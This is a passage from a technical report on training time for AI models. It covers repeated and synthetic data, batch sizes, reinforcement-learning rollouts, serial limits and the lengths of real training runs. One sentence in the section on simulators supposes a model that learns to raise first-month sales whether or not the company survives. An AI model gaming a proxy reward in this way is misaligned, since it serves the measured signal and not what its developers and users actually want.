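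For related material, these savings can nearly cancel the rise in compute per item as a model stores more. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model can cover four times as many languages equally well with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens. That takes 3.8 times the compute, so the compute per language hardly changes. Under the square law for unrelated facts, storing four times as many facts would take 16 times the compute.

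A model also needs spare capacity to learn more. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with 6 million parameters, mostly on English, and then trained them on Spanish. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had little spare capacity left, so it could improve at Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English.

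They also found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones that started from the same pretraining loss, and Li and colleagues saw a similar trend between 1 and 3 billion parameters. *CLaaS* (2026), however, cites a 2025 study in which forgetting got worse with model size. This may be because larger models often start with more ability and so have more to lose.

Whether rehearsal helps also depends on which old abilities the developer wants to keep. In the web-page experiments, rehearsal improved performance on mathematics questions and on documentation for NumPy, a Python library that predates the first web pages in the collection. It hurt performance on documentation for PyTorch, which was released in 2016, because it gave too much weight to pages older than the library.

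## How does repeating scarce data affect training time?

Training a model to a given level of performance takes longer with repeated data than with fresh data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a language model for 20 passes over the same billion tokens. It performed about as well as a model trained once on six to eight billion fresh tokens, so it needed roughly three times as many steps. Repeated data also work best with small batches, which leave less work to divide among chips at each step.

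### The supply of text

Compute-optimal training needs about twice as much text for every fourfold increase in compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3 percent. At those rates, a developer needs about twice as much text each year, but the supply hardly grows.

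Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the size of that stock. Google's index held roughly 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token:

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the text on the web. It judges that only 10 to 40 percent of this text, or about 50 to 200 trillion tokens, is good enough to train on, but that developers can use it several times. Adjusting for both quality and repetition, it puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

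Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. If the largest data sets doubled every year after that, they would reach 300 trillion in 2028, which is also the median forecast of Villalobos and colleagues. Paying people to write more would hardly help, because ten million people typing full time for a year would produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The shortage may come later for companies that improve their methods faster than they add compute. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less compute than that. But some languages are already short of text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content. For Basque or Punjabi, filtering one common web collection leaves only around 100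 million tokens. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, so new pages add less human writing than their number suggests.

### From useful repetition to overfitting

A model doesn't learn everything it could from a text in one pass, so another pass helps. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured by how much. They trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes, and fitted the formula

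effective data = unique data × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−repeats/15)))

where the number of repeats is the number of passes minus one. A repeated token takes as long to process as a fresh one, so the formula also shows how much longer training takes than it would with enough fresh data, at the same batch size:

| Passes | Worth in fresh data | Training time compared with fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × unique data | 1.1 × |
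| 16 | 10.5 × | 1.5 × |
| 40 | 14.9 × | 2.7 × |
| 100 | 16.0 × | 6.3 × |

Repeating data a few times gives almost the same loss as training on fresh data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens.

Training too long on repeated data can make a model worse. After enough passes, the model starts to memorize its training texts, so its loss on them keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises. This overfitting happened in some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, such as those with 44 passes. The formula does not include this effect. In it, further passes eventually stop helping but never do harm.

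### Regularization, larger models and ensembles

Regularization methods discourage memorization. A common one is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero at every step, so that only patterns the data keep reinforcing stay strong. Kim and colleagues at Stanford University tested weight decay on models trained with just 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual amount, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With up to 30 times as much weight decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew.

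They then built an ensemble by training several models separately, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of texts, and averaging their predictions.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Tuned number of passes and model size | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

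The last three are extrapolations. The lowest would be worth 5.17 times as much data as the standard method. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and was worth 3.75 times as much.

The members of an ensemble don't depend on one another, so five models can train on five clusters in the time it takes to train one. However, answering a question with all five takes five times as much compute as answering it with one. Kim and colleagues avoided this by training a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement, but the additional training run adds to the total training time.

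Larger models also need fewer passes. With strong weight decay, the best number of passes fell from 16 for a model with 150 million parameters to 8 for one with 1.4 billion. But Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that having too little data hurts larger models more. To compensate, they also trained on a second copy of each text with random tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Chips can process both copies at once, so this takes more compute but not more steps.

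### Small batches and long runs

These studies kept the batch size fixed across their main experiments. Min, of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI, varied it and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. The models had 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the pools of unique text ranged from 0.333 to 3 billion tokens. The results below are the best for the largest model on the 1-billion-token pool with the original recipe. The number of steps follows from the batch size, counted in sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the number of passes.

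| Batch size | Passes | Steps | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 16 | 31,000 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 12 | 11,000 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

A batch of 64 was also best for the two smaller models. Repeating the experiment on three different pools changed the loss by only a few thousandths, so chance doesn't explain the pattern.

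The likely reason is gradient noise. In a single pass, noise mostly slows learning. When data repeat, it also makes memorization harder, because the updates from small batches vary too much for the parameters to fit the details of individual texts. Late in training, the model with a batch of 512 had a lower loss on its training text than the one with 64 but a higher loss on unseen text, so too much of what it had learned was specific to the pool. Below 64, the extra steps per pass led to overfitting.

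The small batch makes training take longer. The best run took 20 times as many steps as the run with 512 sequences per batch, but used only 2.5 times the compute. It made 2.5 times as many passes over the data, with eight times as many steps in each. Adding chips can't make up the difference by processing more text per step, because that would require a larger batch.

Other regularization can replace part of the noise from small batches. Min mixed the documents into new sequences before every pass, used the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens, and applied weight decay to them. These changes lowered the loss from 3.124 to 3.030 at a batch size of 512, and from 2.977 to 2.946 at 64. The gap between the two sizes shrank by over 40 percent but didn't close. Shallue and colleagues, by contrast, had found no harm from large batches in themselves. The changes also raised the best number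 of passes at a batch size of 64 from 20 to 32.

Min also tried to get the benefit of small batches while still using large ones. Shrinking the batch during training, merging separately trained copies of the model, and adding artificial noise didn't improve the trade-off between time and loss. DiLoCo, in which copies train separately between synchronizations, looked more promising. It didn't consistently lower the loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

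### A run of 22.6 years

To see what this would mean for a large model, Min extrapolated to 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. In the fits, the best number of passes grows roughly with the square root of the unique data and falls as the model grows, while the best batch size grows more slowly than the data. They give about 214 passes and a batch of 1,536 sequences:

steps = 214 × 10¹³ / (1,536 × 4,096) ≈ 340 million

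training time = 340 million × 2.1 seconds ≈ 22.6 years

With four H100s sharing each sequence, the run would use 6,144 chips. By the 6*ND* rule it would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which a data center the size of xAI's Colossus 2 could perform in about a month if the work could be divided freely. The run is so long because its steps must be done one after another, not because of the total compute.

Min warns that this is an extreme extrapolation and only an illustration. The model is 47 times larger than any in the experiments, and the pool is over 3,000 times larger. The batch-size fit rests on 12 observations and is typically off by nearly 30 percent even on those. Mixture-of-experts models might also behave differently.

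The figure also assumes that the developer trains until the loss is within 0.001 of its minimum, which few would do. In the actual runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the second half of the 32 passes lowered the loss by only 0.021, so a developer could have halved the training time by accepting a slightly higher loss.

### Chips and time as separate budgets

A total in FLOP doesn't tell a developer whether such a run is possible, because 1,000 chips for a day and one chip for 1,000 days provide the same compute. Min therefore treats chips and time as separate budgets, which gives four cases:

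| | Unlimited time | Limited time |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited chips** | Use the best batch size and number of passes | Use larger batches, or divide each step among more chips |
| **Limited chips** | Use the same recipe, but process each batch in pieces | Choose batch size, passes and division of work together |

The largest companies may already have plenty of chips but limited time. Meta reported using 32,000 chips for Llama 4, five times as many as the 22.6-year run would need.

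With a short deadline, large batches are better because they process more text in the available steps. With a longer deadline, they can give a higher loss than smaller batches, even though they use more chips. When the deadline allowed 8,000 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss. When it allowed 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on 16 chips did better, because the large batch had already reached its best loss and further training didn't improve it.

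A developer with 64 chips could train one model on 16 of them, use the other 48 to train three more, and combine all four in an ensemble. Min left ensembles out because they take more compute to run.

Spare chips can also shorten each step while the batch stays the same. In Min's simulation of H100 clusters, using eight times as many chips, with one sequence per chip instead of eight, made training the 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.7 times as fast, with no change in loss. Splitting a 70-billion-parameter model more finely across eight times as many chips made training 3.75 times as fast, and splitting it further gave no additional speed-up. With that 3.75-fold speed-up, the 22.6-year run would still take six years on about 49,000 chips.

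### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a language model write more training text. Chips can generate millions of documents in parallel, so this takes compute but need not take long. The effect on later training depends on whether the developer wants to reach a given loss sooner or get the lowest possible loss from scarce text.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text and mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds original ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster, and training on newly generated textbooks alone was clearly worse. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because the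 web text was unfiltered and rephrasing also cleans it up, so a developer who already filters carefully should expect a smaller speedup.

With scarce text, synthetic data can make training longer. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each document 32 times. This helped a 300-million-parameter model as much as having 1.48 times the original data. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between its parts raised it to 1.80. But the best runs with these long documents took five times as many steps as those with simple rephrasing. With the settings that suited simple rephrasing, the advantage of the long documents no longer grew with the amount of generated text.

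Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge that wasn't in the 200 million tokens. A model five times as large gained even more from the same synthetic text, which is evidence against the gain coming only from the transfer of the generator's knowledge to a weaker model. This result doesn't show whether a generator trained only on the scarce text would work as well.

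Training each new model on the output of the last can also make the text more uniform and less realistic, a problem called model collapse. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rephrased text, but they tested only one round. Even tiny amounts of human text may prevent collapse, according to research reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026). Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output and discard mistakes before the next model trains on them.

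## Does learning by trial and error speed up in the same way?

In reinforcement learning, more chips let a model make more attempts at once, but they do much less to shorten a single attempt. If every update has to wait for a half-hour attempt, a run of 1,000 updates takes about three weeks on any number of chips. Developers can shorten such a run by generating text faster or by letting updates use attempts from a slightly older version of the model, but neither method speeds up a robot arm or a laboratory test.

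### The loop and its two serial parts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a written solution to a mathematics problem. The model generates a batch of rollouts, a program scores them, and the chips update the parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for language models, compares several attempts at the same problem:

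advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a score of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and the tokens in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

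Chips can generate thousands of rollouts side by side. But the model has to write each one in order, because every token depends on the tokens before it. The updates also have to follow one another, because each batch of rollouts should come from the latest model. If every update waits for its own batch,

shortest training time = updates × (longest rollout + scoring + update)

At 100 tokens per second, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 1,000 seconds. A thousand updates take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, even if scoring and updating take no time. Pretraining avoids this wait because the text already exists.

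### How fast can a model write?

Recent systems often write more slowly than 100 tokens per second. Koparkar gives results from November 2026 for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on a benchmark that times models as they work for AI agents:

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second for each request | 56 | 50 |
| Tokens per second for the whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |

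The newer chips produced 28 times as many tokens per chip, but answered each request slightly more slowly. NVIDIA chose these runs to compare efficiency at a minimum of 50 tokens per second, so they don't show either machine's top speed. Operators tend to use better hardware to serve more requests, as these runs show. At 50 tokens per second, the 100,000-token rollout takes 33 minutes and the 1,000 updates take 23 days.

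The time it takes to read memory is one limit on how fast a model can generate rollouts. To generate a token, the chips have to read every parameter the model uses for it. For a model with 8 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, that is 16 gigabytes, which an H100 reads in 4.8 milliseconds. One chip therefore can't generate a single rollout faster than about 210 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle most of that time. Generating many rollouts together keeps those units busier, because each reading of the parameters produces a token for every rollout. With enough rollouts, though, the extra arithmetic and stored intermediate results slow each rollout down.

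Spreading the model over more chips shortens the time needed to read it, since each chip reads only its own part. The fixed delay of each operation then becomes the limit. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates this limit for the A100, a chip NVIDIA released in 2020. A matrix multiplication that uses the chip well takes at least about 100 microseconds, and a typical model needs about 200 of them in a row for each token, so each token takes at least about 20 milliseconds, for a maximum of about 50 tokens per second. A tiny multiplication takes only 4.5 microseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second, but at that size the chip does hardly any useful arithmetic.

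A developer can therefore generate tokens faster by leaving some hardware idle. At 500 tokens per second, the 1,000 updates would take 2.3 days instead of 23. Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Checking is faster than writing because the large model can process the drafted tokens together instead of producing them one at a time.

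In November 2026, MLPerf added a reinforcement learning test that trains Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, using GRPO. NVIDIA finished it in 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Vera Rubin chips (178 chip-hours). We can't calculate scaling efficiency from this result because it covers only one cluster size. Fixed delays in generating text may be one reason Vera Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast as the GB300 on this test.

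### Learning from outdated rollouts

In the simplest system, the chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model take turns, and the update can't start until the slowest rollout finishes. If 767 rollouts take two minutes and one takes twenty, most of the generating chips are idle for eighteen minutes.

Asynchronous training removes much of this waiting. Some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model. In PipelineRL, one version of this, the updating chips send out the new parameters after each update, and the generating chips use these to finish the rollouts in progress. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared this with the more common method of generating a large batch and making several updates from it. Both reached about the same final score, but PipelineRL needed less compute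 because its chips spent less time idle. It worked best when the updates could run up to eight steps ahead of the generation.

Asynchronous training also weakens the serial limit. If a rollout can be eight updates old when the model learns from it, about eight updates fit into the time of one rollout, and the 23 days in the example shrink to just under three.

The price is that the model learns from the behavior of an earlier version of itself. Developers correct for this by weighting the outdated data:

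weight = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

These weights can become extreme when applied to whole rollouts. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1 percent higher, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that one rollout dominates the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies such weights as a source of noisy gradients. Developers usually weight single tokens instead and cap the weights, which reduces the noise but leaves some of the error.

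Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much outdated data plain GRPO can tolerate. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, sending new parameters to the generating chips once every *S* updates. If *S* or the learning rate was too high, the average score eventually collapsed. The highest safe learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/*S*, so doubling the interval roughly halved it.

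This rule could cancel the time saved. With eight times as many updates per rollout but an eighth of the learning rate, the model moves about as far per hour as before. This problem only applies to runs close to the limit, and to GRPO without the corrections that large developers use. Song and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate can merely postpone a collapse. In unstable runs, halving the learning rate allowed about twice as many updates before the score fell, so a run can improve for a long time and still be unstable.

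Better corrections for old rollouts help a great deal. *GAC* (2026) tested several methods on rollouts 16 updates old. Earlier corrections scored 4 to 5 points below training on fresh rollouts. The paper's method, which adjusts the gradients, averaged 53.7 percent with Qwen3-8B, compared with 53.8 for fresh rollouts. It also remained stable with rollouts 32 updates old, where plain GRPO collapsed completely.

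Rollouts from long tasks are the hardest to keep up to date. *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that a minority of tokens are much more outdated than the rest, and its method limits how much training can change the model's behavior on those tokens. Discarding the oldest rollouts, which seems simpler, may remove mostly harder problems because these take longer to solve (*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, 2026).

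### How much does more compute improve the result?

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how scores rise with compute in reinforcement learning. They trained mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the share that the model solved among 1,000 problems it had not trained on. The score followed an S-shaped curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

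Here *C* is the compute used so far, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With the team's best recipe, ScaleRL, *B* was about 2 in one set of runs. The curve then gives:

| Share of the possible gain | Compute, as a multiple of *C*ₘ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 99% | 10 |

Close to the ceiling, halving the remaining gap takes about 1.4 times the compute, compared with 50 to 90 times to halve the reducible loss in pretraining. But the ceiling is specific to the model, recipe and set of problems, and in ScaleRL's case it was only 61 percent. Once a run gets near it, adding compute improves performance very little.

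Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the score followed the forecast up to 100,000 chip-hours and 7,400 updates. Changes to the method could raise the curve's ceiling, which went from 52 to 61 percent when an early version of the recipe computed the model's last layer with more precise numbers. A larger mixture-of-experts model outscored the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

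Larger batches slowed progress at first but led to a higher performance ceiling, which makes extra chips more useful. Min found the opposite for repeated text, where small batches gave the best result. Raising the limit on rollout length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens similarly made early learning less efficient but raised the final score, so the best results also took more serial time per rollout.

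Later measurements cast some doubt on whether the S-shaped curve applies generally. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B for 200 updates and fitted both the S-shaped curve and a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly, so 200 updates weren't enough to show which was better. When they continued to 350 updates, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler curve, which has no ceiling, while the run on mathematics and programming leveled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. According to the same paper, Meta reported steady gains of the simpler kind for its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

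A higher score also doesn't always mean the model can solve more problems. Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,024 tries at each problem. On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised success on the first try from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 percent. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, training also raised first-try success, but the trained model solved fewer problems within 1,024 tries than the original model did. It had become more reliable with the methods it used most and had nearly stopped using others that some problems required.

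### Is one bit per attempt too little?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on long tasks wastes compute because the model gets so little information from each attempt. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. At a loss of 2 nats, each token carries about 2.9 bits, so 100,000 tokens carry about 290,000 bits. Ord estimated that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

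One bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in a verdict is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

| Success rate | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

Longer tasks usually make this worse on both counts, since the model writes more tokens per attempt and succeeds less often.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes all bits are equally useful. Most of the information in a text is irreducible noise or detail that no user will ever ask about, while a verdict relates directly to the ability that the developer wants. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with about 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, less than 4 percent of the compute it had used for pretraining. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though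 the two models had almost the same loss.

A few bits may be enough when the model already has the ability and only needs to use it more often. For example, picking one method out of eight takes three bits. Cheng and colleagues compared the methods that Qwen3-14B used before and after training, and found that 87 percent of the trained model's answers followed a method that the original had used in 16 tries at the same question. The methods in the other 13 percent might be new, or too rare to show up in 16 tries. There is less reason to think a few bits are enough when the model has to build an ability from nothing.

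Developers can also get more information out of each attempt. Running 20 separate tests on a program gives up to 20 bits, instead of the one bit from a single pass-or-fail result. ScaleRL drops problems that the model already solves at least 90 percent of the time, and ignores those on which all attempts in a group get the same score. Both changes raised the performance ceiling.

Ord's argument matters less for training time than for cost, because a developer with enough chips can run a thousand rollouts at once and get a thousand results in the time it takes to get one. Task length is a harder problem, because longer tasks make every rollout take longer.

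### Simulators and the real world

Developers could use chips to generate experience from games very quickly. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 9 hours by playing 44 million games against itself, most of them on 5,000 specialized chips. Each move took about 40 milliseconds, so a 100-move game lasted 4 seconds. The system made 700,000 updates in total, or one every 46 milliseconds. That is about 86 updates in the time it took to play one such game, so the system could not have waited for a game to finish before each update.

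OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, collected about 45,000 years of play in ten months by running many games in parallel. That is more than 50,000 times real speed.

A physical experiment can't run faster than the world does. If every update needs a fixed wait, Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster computing:

largest speed-up = 1 + computing time / waiting time

Suppose an update needs 1,000 attempts by a robot at one minute each, and then an hour of computing.

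| Robots | Wait per update | Largest speed-up from more chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 minutes | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 61 |
| 10,000 | 1 minute | 61 |

With one robot, even unlimited computing power would save only 6 percent of the time. With a hundred, better chips become worthwhile. Adding robots beyond 1,000 doesn't shorten the wait, because each attempt still takes a minute. Google ran robots in parallel on a small scale in 2016, when 6 to 14 robot arms made over 800,000 attempts to grasp objects in two months.

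A good simulator removes most of the wait. In 2025, Younggyo Seo and colleagues trained a controller for a walking humanoid robot in about 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics chip by simulating thousands of robots at once. The controller then worked on a real robot. Walking suits this method because programs can model rigid limbs and hard floors quite accurately. Folding laundry is harder to simulate, so the company Physical Intelligence let its robots practice on real objects that year. Practice more than doubled how much work they did per hour on some of the hardest tasks. The robots could learn from a limited number of real attempts because they started from a model already trained on human demonstrations.

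Nobody has an accurate simulator for most of biology or business. If each update requires a new laboratory test that takes a day, 1,000 updates take 2.7 years. If a model learns to run companies and each update requires waiting three years to see whether they succeed, 100 updates take 300 years, no matter how many companies it runs at once. A developer could cut the wait to a month by rewarding an earlier sign of success, such as first-month sales, but the model would then learn to raise those sales whether or not the company survives.

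## Have real training runs become shorter?

The largest training runs have become longer, by a factor of about 1.5 each year for models released since 2018. Developers got faster chips and more of them, but used them to train much larger models on more data. Meanwhile, the time needed to repeat an old result has fallen steeply.

### Larger jobs on better hardware

Epoch AI studied 63 models released from 2018 on, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It fitted a yearly growth rate to each of the factors that make up compute:

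| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 × | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 × | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 × | 1.37 to 1.71 |

Total compute grew 4.2-fold a year, but the three rates multiply to only about 3.6 because some figures are missing for some models. Utilization may also have grown about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

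Faster chips and larger clusters together raised hardware speed about 2.4-fold a year. If developers had kept training the same model at the same utilization, each year's run would have taken less than half as long as the last. But they made the job about four times larger each year, so runs took longer. This growth exceeds Gustafson's scaling, in which the job grows only enough to keep the running time about the same.

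A newer analysis by Epoch AI covers 38 language models released since 2020 that ranked among the five largest of their time. Their training time grew about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The two analyses select models differently and their ranges overlap, so the lower rate isn't good evidence that this growth has slowed.

The supply of chips helps explain why developers lengthened their runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company that wants the computing power used in its largest run to grow fourfold a year must therefore use a growing share of the world's chips or train for longer.

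### When does a longer run stop paying off?

A developer who starts a long run today is committed to today's chips and methods, and a competitor who starts later can use better ones. In Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, this gives a limit on how long a run is worth continuing. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date *T*, has a fixed budget, and buys all the chips at the starting date *S*. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, then

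total compute ∝ e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Waiting one more day makes the chips better by a fraction *g* (per day) and the run shorter by a fraction 1/(*T* − *S*). Waiting pays as long as the first fraction is larger. At the best starting date they are equal, so

best length of run = 1/*g*

The deadline itself drops out. In 2022, the price-performance of chips was growing at a rate of 0.28 a year, which gives 3.6 years. But methods improve as well, and budgets grow, and these rates add to *g*:

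| What improves while the developer waits | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 6.5 months |

A developer that can add newly bought chips during the run has no reason to wait for its budget to grow. In a calculation added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues found that this raises the limit with all three improvements from 6.5 to 10.2 months.

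Epoch AI's newer analysis leaves budgets out for that reason. It assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year and that chips' computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. Together these give a rate of ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and a limit of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, the longest training runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

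The optimum is quite flat. With the same rates and a deadline twelve months away, the options compare as follows, where 1 unit is a month of training with today's chips and methods:

| Start | Length of run | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 months | 12.0 |
| In 3.4 months | 8.6 months | 12.8 |
| In 6 months | 6 months | 12.1 |
| In 9 months | 3 months | 8.6 |

Shortening the run from the 8.6-month limit to 6 months reduces effective compute by only 6 percent. If the company starts the shorter run at once instead of waiting, it can also sell the model months earlier.

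Sevilla and colleagues think the limit can hold even if companies don't plan for it. When many laboratories start runs at different times, those whose runs are closest to the best length will tend to release the strongest models in any given quarter. They expect real runs to be shorter than their estimates, partly because nobody wants to tie up money in a long project when progress is hard to predict. Their argument doesn't cover a developer who rents a small share of a cloud company's chips, who should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many chips at once.

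Failures are another reason for caution. When Meta trained the language model OPT, it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two at a time. Breakdowns have since become more manageable, as Meta's later Llama run showed, and they don't by themselves favor short runs, because twice as many chips running for half as long will break down about as often in total. Mistakes in the training recipe do favor short runs, because a team that discovers one after six months and has to start again loses half a year, however reliable its chips are.

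### Known durations in 2025 and 2026

Companies with the largest models rarely publish how long they trained. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days in 2022 and Llama 3.1 405B took at least 78 days in 2024, so these two don't show the growth in training time that Epoch AI found across dozens of models. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 chips. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 32B in about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including later training stages. The American start-up Arcee pretrained Trinity Large, released in January 2026, in 33 days on 2,048 newer chips.

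Epoch AI's trend, traced back from its crossing point, implies that the largest runs at the end of 2026 should last about seven and a half months. All of these runs are much shorter. However, the last three are weak evidence because they used far less compute than the largest models of their time, which could by itself explain why they were short.

Anthropic provides a more informative figure. It reports using less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, including record-setting ones. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, and Kaplan adds that public estimates had typically been too high. If compute had grown 4.2-fold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a model of late 2026 would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 30 times Anthropic's upper figure.

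Microsoft's Atlanta site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week, by Lee's estimate of its capacity. The actual runs surely took longer, since a company rarely gives one model a whole site and reinforcement learning has to wait for rollouts. But a leading model in 2026 evidently didn't need a seven-month run on the largest cluster. The 10²⁶ figure doesn't cover every Claude model, and a reply to backslashN's post suggests the Mythos and Fable models may have used more, so the largest runs could still be getting longer.

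### The same result with less compute

In 2019, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 for a week on 32 Google chips. By January 2026, a developer with a single machine of eight H100s could train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests in about three hours. Part of that speedup came from hardware and part from algorithmic progress, which means methods that reach the same result with fewer operations.

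In an early measurement, OpenAI found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than it had in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cheaper hardware at the pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. Compute requirements fell faster on other tasks, over shorter periods. The Transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, and OpenAI's second Dota 2 system needed a fifth of the compute of the first, three months later.

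Newer estimates have to deal with models that no longer share a single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed

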